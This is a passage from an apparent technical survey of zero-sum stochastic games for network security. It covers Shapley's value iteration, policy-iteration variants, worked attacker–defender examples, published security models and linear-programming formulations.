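Successive guesses therefore change less and less and converge to some v\* with Tv\* = v\*. This v\* is unique, because if there were two at distance D, the inequality would give D ≤ γD, which is possible only if D = 0. After n rounds from a starting guess v₀, the error is at most γⁿ‖v₀ − v\*‖.

We still have to show that the players can guarantee v\*. Suppose the attacker plays, in every state, an optimal strategy for the table built from v\*. Then, whatever the defender does, the expected payoff of the current stage plus γ times v\* at the next state is at least v\* at the current state. Applying this n times shows that the first n discounted payoffs, plus γⁿ times v\* at the state then reached, have an expected total of at least v\* at the starting state. The γⁿ term goes to zero as n grows, so the attacker can guarantee at least v\*. By the same argument, the defender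 can hold the attacker to at most v\*. Therefore v\* is the value of the stochastic game, and both players have optimal stationary strategies.

The recursion's speed of convergence depends on the discount factor γ. The bound on the error halves about every 7 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about every 69 at γ = 0.99. Models with short stages can therefore need many more rounds, because their discount factors are close to 1.

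The recursion usually approaches the value without reaching it. *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (Vrieze, 1987) gives a game whose payoffs, probabilities and discount factor are all rational but whose value is irrational. No finite sequence of arithmetic operations on rational numbers can produce such a value, which is also why a single LP can solve only special classes of stochastic game.

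### The two-state game solved

Write C and F for the values of Clean and Foothold. With γ = 1/2, the two tables become:

| Clean | Block | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | −1 + C/2 | (C + F)/4 |
| Wait | 2 + C/2 | C/2 |

| Foothold | Scan | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltrate | C/2 | 10 + F/2 |
| Hide | 4 + F/2 | F/2 |

The recursion starts with C = F = 0, as if the game ended after this stage. The Clean table then has rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0). The defender can lose nothing by being idle and the attacker can lose nothing by waiting, so the value is 0. The Foothold table has rows (0, 10) and (4, 0), and the formula gives 40/14, or about 2.857.

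In the second round, Foothold is worth something, and so attacking has a purpose. The Clean table now has rows (−1, 0.714) and (2, 0), with a value of 0.385. The Foothold table has rows (0, 11.429) and (5.429, 1.429), with a value of 4.021. The next rounds go as follows, together with the defender's best strategy in the tables solved in that round:

| Round | Value of Clean | Value of Foothold | Probability of blocking | Probability of scanning |
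|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.857 | 0 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 0.385 | 4.021 | 0.192 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 4.539 | 0.233 | 0.632 |
| 4 | 0.818 | 4.779 | 0.244 | 0.627 |
| Limit | 1 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.625 |

The largest error starts at 5 and falls to 2.14, 0.98, 0.46 and 0.22, a little faster than the guaranteed halving.

Vrieze shows how to bound the true value of every state without knowing the limit. The lower bound is the current guess plus γ/(1 − γ) times the smallest change in the last round, and the upper bound is the current guess plus γ/(1 − γ) times the largest. Here γ/(1 − γ) is 1, and the changes in the fourth round were 0.160 and 0.240, so Clean is worth between 0.98 and 1.06, and Foothold between 4.94 and 5.02.

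To check the limit, put C = 1 and F = 5 into the tables. Clean has rows (−0.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 0.5). If the defender blocks with probability 1/4, the attacker's two options pay:

- Attack: 1/4 × (−0.5) + 3/4 × 1.5 = 1.
- Wait: 1/4 × 2.5 + 3/4 × 0.5 = 1.

If the attacker attacks with probability 1/2, the defender's expected loss is 1/2 × (−0.5) + 1/2 × 2.5 = 1 from blocking and 1/2 × 1.5 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 1 from being idle. Both players are indifferent, and the table's value equals the assumed C.

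Foothold has rows (0.5, 12.5) and (6.5, 2.5). The defender scans with probability 5/8, and the attacker exfiltrates with probability 1/4:

- Exfiltrate: 5/8 × 0.5 + 3/8 × 12.5 = 5.
- Hide: 5/8 × 6.5 + 3/8 × 2.5 = 5.
- Scan: 1/4 × 0.5 + 3/4 × 6.5 = 5.
- Idle: 1/4 × 12.5 + 3/4 × 2.5 = 5.

So an attacker who has got in hides three-quarters of the time, even though the only large payoff in the game comes from exfiltrating. The defender scans so often that hiding, with the downtime it causes, is worth as much to the attacker as exfiltrating.

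### The value is unique but the strategies need not be

Equilibrium strategies need not be unique, even though v\* is. In the first round above, the attacker in Clean could attack with any probability up to 2/3 and still guarantee the table's value of 0. If the game ended after that stage, all of these strategies would be optimal. The optimal strategies for a table always form a convex set with finitely many corners, which may be a single point.

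Vrieze proves that games with one optimal strategy per player are typical, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs can turn any game into one of them, and it remains one under any small enough further change. But security models are not typical in this sense. For example, if a modeller lists two monitors that detect the same attacks at the same cost, the defender can split probability between them in any proportion.

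Having multiple equilibria causes little trouble in a zero-sum game. Any optimal strategy for the attacker forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the defender, and all these equilibria have the same value, so the defender doesn't need to guess which one the attacker has chosen. However, two correct programs can return different strategies for the same network, and a published probability may be one of many that are optimal.

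### A game with a known last stage

As Kalogiannis notes in restating Shapley's proof, the guess after t rounds of the recursion is the value of the game stopped after t stages. Starting from zero, the first round solves the last stage, the second solves the stage before it, and so on. This is backward induction, and it solves a game with a fixed number of stages exactly in that many rounds. If a final state has its own value, such as the loss from ending the week with an infected server, that value replaces its starting zero.

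The rounds in the table above, read from the bottom up, give the strategies for each stage of a four-stage game. The defender in Clean blocks with probability 0.244 at the first stage, 0.233 at the second and 0.192 at the third. At the last stage the defender doesn't block at all, because a foothold gained then is worth nothing. Scanning becomes more frequent towards the end. When several stages remain, the strategy is already very close to the stationary one.

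### Policy iteration

Shapley's recursion is slow when γ is near 1 because each round looks only one stage further ahead. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp's 1966 paper *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* offered a way to look much further. They wrote for games that never end and have no discounting. As *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff* (2012) recounts, they assumed in effect that every state remains reachable from every other whatever the players do, and Denardo independently found the same idea for discounted games in 1967. *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) includes the discounted version as a short program:

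1. Build each state's table from the current guesses and find the defender's optimal strategy in it.
2. Hold that strategy fixed, which leaves the attacker with an MDP.
3. Solve the MDP completely, and use its values as the next guesses.
4. Stop when the values barely change.

In the two-state game, the first round from (0, 0) has the defender never block but scan with probability 5/7. The attacker's best reply is to attack in Clean and hide in Foothold, which is worth 1.905 from Clean and 5.714 from Foothold. This short-sighted defender would therefore lose nearly twice as much as necessary from a clean start. The second round has the defender block with probability 0.241 and scan with probability 0.629, and the values fall to 1.034 and 5.030. After the third round, they are 1.0008 and 5.0007. Shapley's recursion would take 13 rounds to guarantee an error below 0.001.

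The estimates approach the game's value from above because each is the most an attacker could gain against a particular defence. A defender can therefore stop after any round and know the largest expected loss the current strategy could allow.

Hoffman and Karp's method requires solving an MDP in every round. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, consider it highly inefficient for this reason, and cite a result that the number of MDPs can grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Van der Wal, whose work Vrieze describes, instead fixed the defender's strategy and updated the attacker's values a chosen number of times, without fully solving the MDP. One update per round gives Shapley's recursion, infinitely many give Hoffman and Karp's method, and every version in between converges.

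#### A faster method that can fail

In 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a round that needs less computation. It takes both players' optimal strategies from the current tables and computes what that pair is worth if the players keep to it forever. Because both strategies are fixed, this only requires solving a set of linear equations. The procedure amounts to Newton's method for Tv = v, and it can be very quick. In the two-state game, if the attacker waits in Clean in the first round, the guesses go from (0, 0) to (0, 4.746) and then to (1.005, 4.998). Winnicki and Srikant report that Van der Wal found the method faster in practice than Shapley's recursion.

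But it can also cycle. One example is a game with a single state, a compromised machine, and a discount factor of 3/4. The attacker can lie low or strike. The defender can tolerate a strike or isolate the machine when the alarm sounds, which ends the game.

| | Tolerate | Isolate on alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lie low | 0; game continues | 0; game continues |
| Strike | 2; game continues | 4; game ends |

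With a starting guess of 0, the table has rows (0, 0) and (2, 4), so the attacker strikes and the defender tolerates it. If they do so forever, the attacker collects 2/(1 − 3/4) = 8, which becomes the next guess. Continuing is then worth 3/4 × 8 = 6, and the table has rows (6, 6) and (8, 4). The attacker now prefers to lie low for a certain 6. But lying low forever gives a payoff of 0, so the next guess is 0 and the procedure alternates between 0 and 8 forever. The true value is 4, with the attacker striking and the defender isolating the machine. Shapley's recursion reaches it in three rounds, going from 0 to 2, 3.5 and 4.

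In an MDP this can't happen, because the values never fall from one strategy to the next. When both players revise their strategies at once, one pushes the values up and the other pushes them down, so the values may not move steadily in one direction. Three researchers claimed in 1973 to have proved that the method always converges, but Vrieze reports that their proof is wrong and that a counterexample by Van der Wal shows the claim is false.

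Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proved convergence for discount factors below 1/3 and for games in which the players have little influence on the next state. The second condition sums, for each state, the gaps between the highest and lowest probabilities of moving to each possible next state, and requires the largest sum to be below (1 − γ)/γ. In the two-state game the largest sum is 2 and the limit is 1, so the method works there without a guarantee. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 0.11, which would exclude almost any network where attacks and defences matter.

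Later repairs have had mixed success. Filar and Tolwinski published a modified version in 1991, but their proof depends on a smoothness assumption that is generally false. Bertsekas's 2021 version converges but needs more storage. Winnicki and Srikant instead apply Shapley's step several times before fixing the strategies, and prove that this converges in every discounted zero-sum game if the number of steps is large enough. At γ = 0.9, their condition requires at least 29 preliminary steps per round. By Shapley's argument, those steps alone reduce the error to less than 5% of its previous value, while the new theorem guarantees only that the whole round reduces it to about 94%. The proof therefore shows that the method converges, but the method is faster than repeating Shapley's step only if it performs better than the guarantee.

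### The recursion in security models

In *A Stochastic Game Approach to Cyber-Physical Security with Applications to Smart Grid*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2018) use Shapley's recursion to solve a game on a small power grid with six transmission lines. Each hour, the attacker can feed false data into the sensors of one line so that the control centre disconnects it, and the defender can protect the sensors of one line. Protection works half the time. The state records which lines have working sensors, giving 64 states, and each round of the recursion involves solving one linear program per state.

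When all six lines are working and both players consider only the current hour, an attack on the most expensive line costs $1,000 if the line is undefended and $500 if it is defended. The defender protects this line with probability 0.41. Both players ignore the cheapest line because it is worth so little. With a discount factor of 0.3, solving the published table of combined payoffs gives a value of about $1,458, compared with about $795 for the single hour. The defender's probability of protecting the most expensive line falls only to 0.37. Guo and colleagues report larger shifts in other states and at higher discount factors. For example, once some lines have failed, the defender may use a free moment to restore one of them.

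The recursion can also show what form a solution takes before anyone computes it. Xie, Wang and Jin (2023), in *Cost-aware Defense for Parallel Server Systems against Reliability and Security Failures*, model an attacker who sends incoming jobs to the longest queue instead of the shortest. They use the game's recursive equation to prove that, at equilibrium, both players switch behaviour when the queue lengths cross certain thresholds. The operator has more reason to protect the system when the queues are more unequal.

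#### Three interdependent nodes

Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar's *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes* includes an example small enough to check by hand, with three nodes whose own values to the defender are 10, 10 and 20. Some of each node's value depends on other nodes, as a mobile phone mast is useless without its controller. Reassigning these shares gives effective values of 11, 7 and 22.

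Nodes also protect one another. An attack on a fully supported node succeeds with probability 0.4 if the defender is elsewhere and 0.2 if the defender is guarding it. With no support, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, and with partial support they fall in between. Losing one node can therefore make the others easier to break into. At each stage, the attacker and defender each pick one node or do nothing. A successful attack gives the attacker the node's effective value.

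After a failed attack or no attack, the game ends with probability 0.3, and if some nodes have already fallen, the defender restores the whole network with probability 0.2. The chance of ending takes the place of a discount factor. Allowing for attacks that succeed, it is at least 0.135 at every stage, so each round of the recursion cuts the error to at most 86.5% of what it was. On that basis, about 85 rounds would be sure to bring the error below 0.0001. The actual computation took 56 to converge to that accuracy. Its results include:

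| Nodes compromised | Attacker's target | Defender guards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Node 1: 0.613; node 3: 0.387 | Node 1: 0.070; node 3: 0.930 | 19.61 |
| Node 1 | Node 2: 0.657; node 3: 0.343 | Node 2: 0.034; node 3: 0.966 | 17.97 |
| Node 2 | Node 1: 0.642; node 3: 0.359 | Node 1: 0.087; node 3: 0.913 | 17.96 |
| Node 3 | Node 1: 0.382; node 2: 0.618 | Node 1: 0.661; node 2: 0.339 | 15.83 |
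| All | Equal probabilities | Equal probabilities | 7.84 |

In the first row, the attacker favours node 1, although node 3 is worth twice as much, because the defender is nearly always at node 3. Counting possible later payoffs, attacking node 1 is worth 19.82 if the defender is elsewhere and 16.77 if the defender is there. For node 3 the figures are 24.09 and 19.27. Weighted by the defender's probabilities, both attacks are worth 19.61, and attacking node 2 is worth at most 18.89, so the equilibrium condition holds.

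The last row is a state with nothing left to attack or guard. Every action has the same effect, so any probabilities are optimal and the published ones are arbitrary. The state still has a value of 7.84 because the defender may restore the network, which gives the attacker new targets.

The second row is inconsistent with the paper's own rule. Under that rule, when node 1 falls, node 2 loses the part of its value that depended on node 1, which leaves its effective value at 7. The published results instead fit a calculation in which node 2 keeps its full value of 10 and has an effective value of 8.75, and other states show similar differences. Applying the rule as written lowers the value of the starting state only slightly, to about 18.8. But once node 1 has fallen, both players always choose node 3, whereas in the published solution the attacker targets node 2 about two-thirds of the time.

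## What chance in the environment changes

In equilibrium play of the two-state game, the attacker turns a clean machine into a foothold with probability 3/16 per stage. This is the product of the probabilities that the attacker attacks (1/2), the defender is idle (3/4) and the exploit works (1/2). The players choose the first two probabilities and would change them if that improved their payoffs. The third is a property of the environment that neither player can change.

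### Choices and chance

Chance affects a real network in several ways. An exploit can fail, a scanner can miss an intruder, a server can crash without being attacked, and a phishing email works only if somebody clicks. The players' actions can change these odds, as an email filter does, but once both have acted, the outcome depends on chance. Sallhammar, Helvik and Knapskog (2006), in *Towards a Stochastic Model for Integrated Security and Dependability Evaluation*, similarly distinguish the time an intrusion takes, which may be random, from the decision to attempt it, which is not.

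Confusing the players' random choices with chance in the environment leads to errors. He (2017), in *Threat Assessment for Multistage Cyber Attacks in Smart Grid Communication Networks*, gives an example in which the defender deploys an intrusion detector with probability 0.5, the attacker uses an exploit with probability 0.4, and the exploit works with probability 0.2. The thesis multiplies the three and calls the result, 0.04, the transition probability for that pair of actions. But once both players have taken those actions, the transition probability is 0.2. The thesis's formulas for future payoffs then average over the players' choices a second time, so this outcome gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.008 instead of 0.04, and later stages count for too little.

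A transition probability also implies an independent draw at every attempt. If an exploit succeeds with probability one half, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 7/8. But "one half" might instead mean that half of all such machines have the patch. An attacker who fails once on a patched machine will fail every time, so three attempts are no better than one. In that case the state has to record whether the machine has the patch, even though the attacker may not know.

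### A more reliable exploit, used less often

Suppose the exploit in the two-state game becomes more reliable and nothing else changes. Solving the game again for several success probabilities gives:

| Exploit works | Value of Clean | Defender blocks | Attacker attacks | Foothold gained per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
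| 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The attacker gains from the better exploit but uses it less. The reason is that the attacker's probabilities have to leave the defender indifferent between blocking and being idle. Write g for what an attack on an idle defender is worth to the attacker, which is the discount factor times the success probability times the difference in value between Foothold and Clean. It is 1/2 × 1/2 × 4 = 1 in the original game and about 1.79 when the exploit always works. If the attacker attacks with probability α, the expected cost of the stage to the defender, beyond the value of remaining in Clean, is:

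- Block: 2(1 − α) − α = 2 − 3α.
- Idle: αg.

The defender's expected losses from blocking and from being idle are equal at α = 2/(3 + g), which falls as g rises. If the attacker kept attacking half the time with the perfect exploit, the defender would lose 0.5 by blocking and 0.89 by being idle. The defender would then always block, and the attacker would do better by waiting.

This depends on the defender knowing about the better exploit. If the defender keeps to the old strategy of blocking a quarter of the time, the attacker's best response is to attack at every opportunity. The expected loss from a clean start is then 2.03, compared with 1.49 if the defender adjusts.

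An unreliable defence has a similarly odd effect, because the defender can end up using it more often. Suppose the scan in Foothold misses one exfiltration in five. When it misses, the defender loses 14 (10 for the data and 4 for the downtime) and the attacker stays in place. The defender's probability of scanning rises from 0.625 to 0.76, although each scan is now worth less. Exfiltrating is less risky than before, so the defender must scan more often to make it no better for the attacker than hiding. The attacker's probability of exfiltrating also rises, from 0.25 to 0.30, and the value of Foothold rises from 5 to 6.08. Both players still learn the true state after each stage, so this problem is simpler than one in which the detector leaves the defender unsure whether anyone has broken in.

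### From strategies to security measures

The value of a game is a discounted sum of payoffs, which gives little indication of how long a server will stay clean. The equilibrium strategies provide a way to calculate this. Once both strategies are fixed, the players' random choices and chance in the environment combine into a single probability for each transition between states, and the game becomes a Markov chain.

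In the two-state game, the chain moves from Clean to Foothold with probability 3/16 per stage. It moves back when the attacker exfiltrates and the defender scans, which has probability 1/4 × 5/8 = 5/32. If play never ended:

- The mean time to a foothold would be 16/3, or about 5.3 stages.
- The mean stay in Foothold would be 32/5, or 6.4 stages.
- The machine would be compromised 6/11 of the time, because moves in the two directions must balance in the long run, and 5/11 × 3/16 = 6/11 × 5/32.

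The number of stages before the attacker gets in varies widely around the mean. The attacker has a better than even chance of getting in within four stages, but about one machine in eight is still uncompromised after ten.

These measures also combine two inconsistent assumptions. The strategies come from a game with a discount factor of 1/2, in which the next stage matters half as much as the current one, but the measures describe what happens if the players follow those strategies forever. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* covers the case where players care about their average payoff over an endless contest. When the same game is solved for that case, the defender blocks with probability 0.71 instead of 0.25, the mean time to a foothold becomes about 35 stages, and the machine is compromised 37% of the time. Security measures of this kind therefore depend heavily on how far ahead the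 modeller assumes the players look.

#### A name server under attack

Sallhammar and colleagues developed this method to put attacks and accidental failures into one model. Reliability engineers had long used Markov chains to model accidental failures, but had mostly left out attacks. Sallhammar and colleagues use the example of a DNS server, which translates internet names into addresses. The server has six states: secure, vulnerable, entered by an attacker, giving out false addresses, down from a software failure, and down from a hardware failure.

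Time is continuous in this model, so chance takes the form of a race. When the server is vulnerable, an attacker who tries to break in needs three hours on average. Meanwhile, an administrator may fix the weakness (120 hours on average), the software may crash (also 120 hours) or the hardware may fail (3,600 hours). Each waiting time follows an exponential distribution, under which the chance of the event in the next minute does not depend on how long the wait has already been. The probability that the attacker wins the race is then the attack's rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

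(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/120 + 1/120 + 1/3600) = 0.952.

A zero-sum game gives the probability that the attacker tries each attack. In each state open to attack, the attacker chooses an action and the system, treated as the opponent, either detects it or does not. In the solution, the attacker tries to break in with probability 0.568. Once inside, the attacker shuts the server down with probability 0.625, otherwise does nothing, and never plants false addresses. Multiplying each attack's rate by the probability that the attacker chooses it gives the rate of that transition in the chain. The break-in rate, for example, is 0.568 × 1/3, or about 0.19 per hour.

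The resulting chain is in a failed state 0.978% of the time, and the first failure comes after 101.6 hours on average. The published rates give a mean time to first failure of about 116 hours without attacks, and about 99 hours with an attacker who always tries to break in and then always shuts the server down. The equilibrium probabilities make little difference here because the server is vulnerable only about 1% of the time. Attacks cause roughly one failure in eight. Most of the downtime comes from hardware faults, which take a day to repair, compared with 20 minutes for a software failure.

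Sallhammar and colleagues state that they chose all the values for illustration. The payoffs deserve the most suspicion. In a smaller example, the attacker receives 1 for an undetected attack, −2 for a detected one, and −3 for giving up when the attack would have gone undetected. With these payoffs, the attacker attacks with probability 0.5. Raising the penalty for detection from 2 to 10 lowers this to 0.21, while raising the penalty for giving up from 3 to 10 increases it to 0.77. The penalty for giving up reflects the attacker's state of mind, and a defender can neither measure it nor easily change it. If it were zero, an attacker who loses by being detected would never attack in this model.

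Lalropuia and Gupta (2019) later followed the same steps, using a zero-sum stochastic game to build a continuous-time Markov chain, then using the chain to calculate the mean time to failure of a cyber-physical system, in which computers control physical equipment. They also formulated a semi-Markov version, in which waiting times need not be exponential.

Li and colleagues also used a chain of this kind to calculate the cloud platform's reliability, but their results contain an error. The long-run probabilities of all the states should add up to 1, yet the published ones for the recommended defence against a far-sighted attacker add up to only 0.93. Because reliability is 1 minus the expected loss, the missing 0.07 counts as perfect operation. Scaling the probabilities up to total 1 lowers the reliability from 87.4% to about 86.5%, barely above the 86.2% for using every defence at once.

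### The chance that play stops

A discount factor can be read as the chance that play continues after each stage, which makes it a kind of environmental chance. In the two-state game with γ = 1/2, play then lasts two stages on average, well short of the average of 5.3 stages needed to gain a foothold. An attack starting from Clean has only a 3/19 chance, or about 16%, of ever reaching a stage in Foothold. This reading also requires that nothing more happens after play stops. If an attacker who loses interest may leave behind a backdoor that someone else later uses, the modeller has to add a final payoff for stopping in Foothold.

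In the DNS model, the chance that the attack ends depends on the state and on what the attacker does. An attacker who tries to break in from the vulnerable state moves on with probability 0.952. Otherwise, a repair or a crash comes first and ends the attack. Because the model already includes this chance of ending, it doesn't need a separate discount factor.

The smart-grid model by He also replaces discounting with a positive chance of stopping in every state, so the probabilities of the possible next states add up to less than 1. The argument is that attackers weigh effort against gain. If the next step would take months and a lot of computing power for little gain, the attacker will probably give up, and a defender who notices this will not add more defences. This is a sensible description of attackers, but it describes a decision, while the model treats stopping as chance. If giving up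 were one of the attacker's actions, the equilibrium would determine its probability, including how it changes when defences improve. With a fixed chance, the modeller has to specify any such change.

The thesis applies the model to a three-stage attack. The attacker gets into an office computer through a phishing email, then takes over a machine that stores operating data, and finally tampers with commands to a solar inverter, the device that feeds a solar plant's power into the grid. An exploit works with probability 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 at the three stages, but in equilibrium the attacker uses one with probability only 0.10, 0 and 0.039. So the attacker hardly ever acts at the last stage, where success is most likely and the physical damage occurs. The thesis attributes this to the risk of detection. However, the payoffs are illustrative, and the double counting of the players' choices makes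 success at one stage worth less at the next.

The stopping rule in this example also doesn't match the argument for it. The list of transitions omits only the outcome in which an exploit fails, so the game stops when an exploit fails. The probability of this is 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 in the first state and zero in the second, where the attacker never uses an exploit. But the model requires a positive chance of stopping in every state.

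### When a deterministic model is good enough

In a deterministic model, the present state and the two players' actions determine the next state. Such a model requires fewer estimates and works just as well for some questions. To find out whether an intruder could ever reach a database, an analyst needs to know only which steps are possible, so a basic attack graph has no probabilities. Chance that affects only the immediate payoff is also harmless, because the modeller can replace the payoff with its average. Treating a nearly certain outcome as certain causes only a small error. If the exploit in the two-state game works 95% of the time, the value of Clean is 1.45, compared with 1.49 if it always works.

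Problems arise when the probability is in the middle of the range. Suppose the exploit works half the time. A defender with the right model would then have an expected loss of 1 from a clean start. A defender who assumes that the exploit never works has no reason to block, and the expected loss is 1.86 against an attacker who takes advantage of this mistake. A defender who assumes that it always works blocks too often. The attacker's best response is to wait and let the defender lose business, which makes the expected loss 1.49. Assuming the worst is the safer mistake in this game, but the loss is still about 50% higher than with the right model.

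Modellers often include chance in the attacker's actions but not in the defender's. In one model, the attacker's exploits have success probabilities, but the defender's actions succeed with probability 1. The author chose this for simplicity and acknowledges that real intrusion detectors have detection rates. In the scanner example, if the scanner misses one theft in five and the defender assumes that it catches them all, the defender will scan too rarely, and an attacker who knows the true rate can exfiltrate data at every opportunity.

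## Which games a single convex program can solve

Shapley's recursion solves a linear program (LP) for every state in every round. A matrix game or a Markov decision process (MDP) needs only one LP, however many states the MDP has. Stochastic games with two active players generally have no such program, but some special cases do.

### One player: values and occupation measures

A minimisation problem is convex if its feasible points form a convex set and the objective's value at the midpoint of any two feasible points is at most the average of its values at those two points. For a maximisation problem, the objective must be concave instead. In both cases, a solver that can find no local improvement has found the best solution. Linear programs (LPs) are the simplest convex problems.

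Suppose a defender in an MDP wants to minimise the discounted total of costs c(s, a). Give each state a positive weight μ(s), such as the probability of starting there. The LP is:

maximise Σₛ μ(s)v(s), subject to v(s) ≤ c(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

Any v that satisfies the constraints is a lower bound on the least possible cost. The least cost also satisfies them, so maximising v gives that cost.

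The dual program has a variable x(s, a) for each state and action. It is the expected number of times the defender takes action a in state s, with later times discounted, and the whole list of these numbers is called an occupation measure. The program is:

minimise Σ c(s, a)x(s, a), subject to Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every s′, and all x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The equations require the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted transitions into it. Every strategy produces an x that satisfies them, and every x that satisfies them comes from a stationary strategy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σₐ x(s, a).

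The office computer from the first section is a small example. An infected machine costs 1 a day, or 2 on a day when the defender reinstalls it, and γ is 0.9. If the defender reinstalls with probability r, the cost from an infected start is

1.9(1 + r)/(0.37 + 0.72r),

which falls from 5.14 at r = 0 to 3.49 at r = 1. This is a curve, and with more states such formulas become complicated. In terms of occupation measures, however, the cost is just the number of waiting days plus twice the number of reinstallations. The point halfway between "always wait" and "always reinstall" then costs exactly the average, 4.31. It corresponds to reinstalling with a probability of about 1/4, because a defender who waits spends more days infected and those days carry more weight.

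Occupation measures also make it easy to add a budget. To keep the discounted number of reinstallations from exceeding 1, the defender adds the constraint x(infected, reinstall) ≤ 1. The best strategy then reinstalls with probability 0.31 and costs 4.19. A limited budget can therefore give the defender a reason to randomise even without an opponent.

Until recently, the known bounds on the number of arithmetic steps needed to solve an LP grew with the number of digits in its data. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, OpenAI showed in November 2026 that this dependence is unnecessary. The number of steps for an MDP can therefore depend only on how many states and actions it has, even when γ is very close to 1.

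### Why a second player spoils it

When both players use stationary strategies, the values solve a set of linear equations whose coefficients depend on the strategies. The solution is a ratio of polynomials in the two players' probabilities. In the two-state game, let the attacker attack with probability a and exfiltrate with probability e, and let the defender block with probability b and scan with probability d. Write m = a(1 − b)/2 for the chance of moving from Clean to Foothold and k = ed for the chance of moving back. The value from a clean start is then

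[2b(2 − 3a)(1 + k) + 2m(10e(1 − d) + 4d(1 − e))] / (1 + m + k).

Within one state's table, the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so it is both convex and concave. The full expression is neither. Suppose the attacker always attacks and always exfiltrates. A defender who always blocks and never scans gains 2, and one who never blocks and always scans breaks even. A defender who blocks half the time and scans half the time loses 0.57. If the loss were convex in the defender's strategy, this third defender would gain at least 1, the average of the other two results.

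The attacker has the same problem. Against a defender who is always idle, an attacker who never attacks or exfiltrates gets 0, and one who always does both gets 6.67. An attacker who does each with probability one half gets only 2, less than 3.33, the average of those two payoffs. A player could get the average by tossing a coin once and keeping to the chosen plan. But a stationary strategy chooses at random again in each state, which produces combinations that neither plan contains, such as failing to block and then failing to scan.

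Occupation measures don't solve this problem. For any fixed defence, the attacker's payoff is linear in the attacker's own occupation measure, but the defence determines which measures are possible. The LP in the values runs into the same difficulty. For a defender who plays column j in state s with probability q(j | s), the constraints become

v(s) ≥ Σⱼ q(j | s)[R(s, i, j) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, i, j) v(s′)] for every attacking action i.

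Both q and v are unknown, and the constraint multiplies them together.

### A value that no linear program can return

For some games, no choice of variables produces an LP. The two-state game provides a counterpart to Vrieze's example of an irrational value if the exploit always works and everything else stays the same.

Write C and F for the values of Clean and Foothold, and let y = (F − C)/2. Subtracting C/2 from every cell of the Clean table leaves rows (−1, y) and (2, 0). Subtracting F/2 from the Foothold table leaves rows (−y, 10) and (4, 0). Neither table has a stable pair of fixed choices when y is positive, so the two-by-two formula gives

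C/2 = 2y/(3 + y) and F/2 = 40/(14 + y).

Because y is the difference between F/2 and C/2,

y = 40/(14 + y) − 2y/(3 + y).

Multiplying out the fractions gives

y³ + 19y² + 30y − 120 = 0.

The left side rises for all positive y, from −70 at y = 1 to 24 at y = 2, so the only positive solution lies between 1 and 2, at about 1.787. The coefficients are whole numbers and the coefficient of y³ is 1, so any rational solution must be a whole number. No whole number lies between 1 and 2, so y is irrational, as are C (about 1.493) and F (about 5.067).

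If an LP with rational data has an optimum, its optimal value is rational, because some optimal solution solves linear equations with rational coefficients. Every payoff, probability and discount factor in this game is rational, but the value of Clean is irrational, so no LP with rational data can have it as its optimal value. With the original exploit, which works half the time, the values happened to be rational, 1 and 5.

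The argument applies only to exact answers and only to LPs. Other convex programs can have irrational solutions even when their data are rational.

### When one player controls the transitions

In a single-controller game, the next state depends on the present state and only one player's action. Parthasarathy and Raghavan showed in 1981 that such zero-sum games have the "orderfield property", meaning that rational data give rational values.

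Suppose the defender is the controller, and let p(i | s) be the probability that the attacker plays row i in state s. The attacker can find the best guarantee by solving:

maximise Σₛ μ(s)v(s), subject to v(s) ≤ Σᵢ p(i | s)R(s, i, j) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, j) v(s′) for every s and j,

where the p(i | s) are non-negative and add up to 1 in each state. The transition probabilities no longer depend on i, so the future value is the same whichever row the attacker plays. The probabilities p therefore multiply only known payoffs, and the constraint is linear. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) sets out this program and its dual, with the players' roles reversed.

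The dual finds the defender's strategy as an occupation measure x(s, j):

minimise Σₛ z(s), subject to z(s) ≥ Σⱼ x(s, j)R(s, i, j) for every s and i, and to the same visit-counting equations as in an MDP.

The occupation measure works here because the attacker cannot affect how often the game visits each state. The total payoff is Σ x(s, j)p(i | s)R(s, i, j), which is linear in x for fixed p and in p for fixed x. The stochastic game then has the same structure as a single matrix game.

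The same approach can handle actions that vary continuously, such as how much computing power to use for scanning. *Polynomial stochastic games via sum of squares optimization* (2008) treats zero-sum games with infinitely many actions and polynomial payoffs. When only one player controls the state transitions, the game reduces to a semidefinite program, a kind of convex program more general than a linear program.

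Few intrusion models qualify, because a good defence usually changes whether an attack succeeds. In the two-state game, blocking stops an attack, so both players affect the move from Clean to Foothold. The assumption that only one player affects transitions is more plausible if the defender's actions reconfigure the network and the attacker only tries to read data from it.

#### Changing encryption keys as a moving target

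*Single Controller Stochastic Games for Optimized Moving Target Defense* (Eldosouky, Saad and Niyato, 2016) models a game between a base station in a wireless sensor network and an eavesdropper who searches for the key by brute force. Long keys would drain too much power, so the station uses short ones and keeps changing them. The state is the current encryption technique and key. The station chooses the next technique and key, which take effect with certainty, and the eavesdropper chooses which technique to attack. The station moves again before the eavesdropper can try every key.

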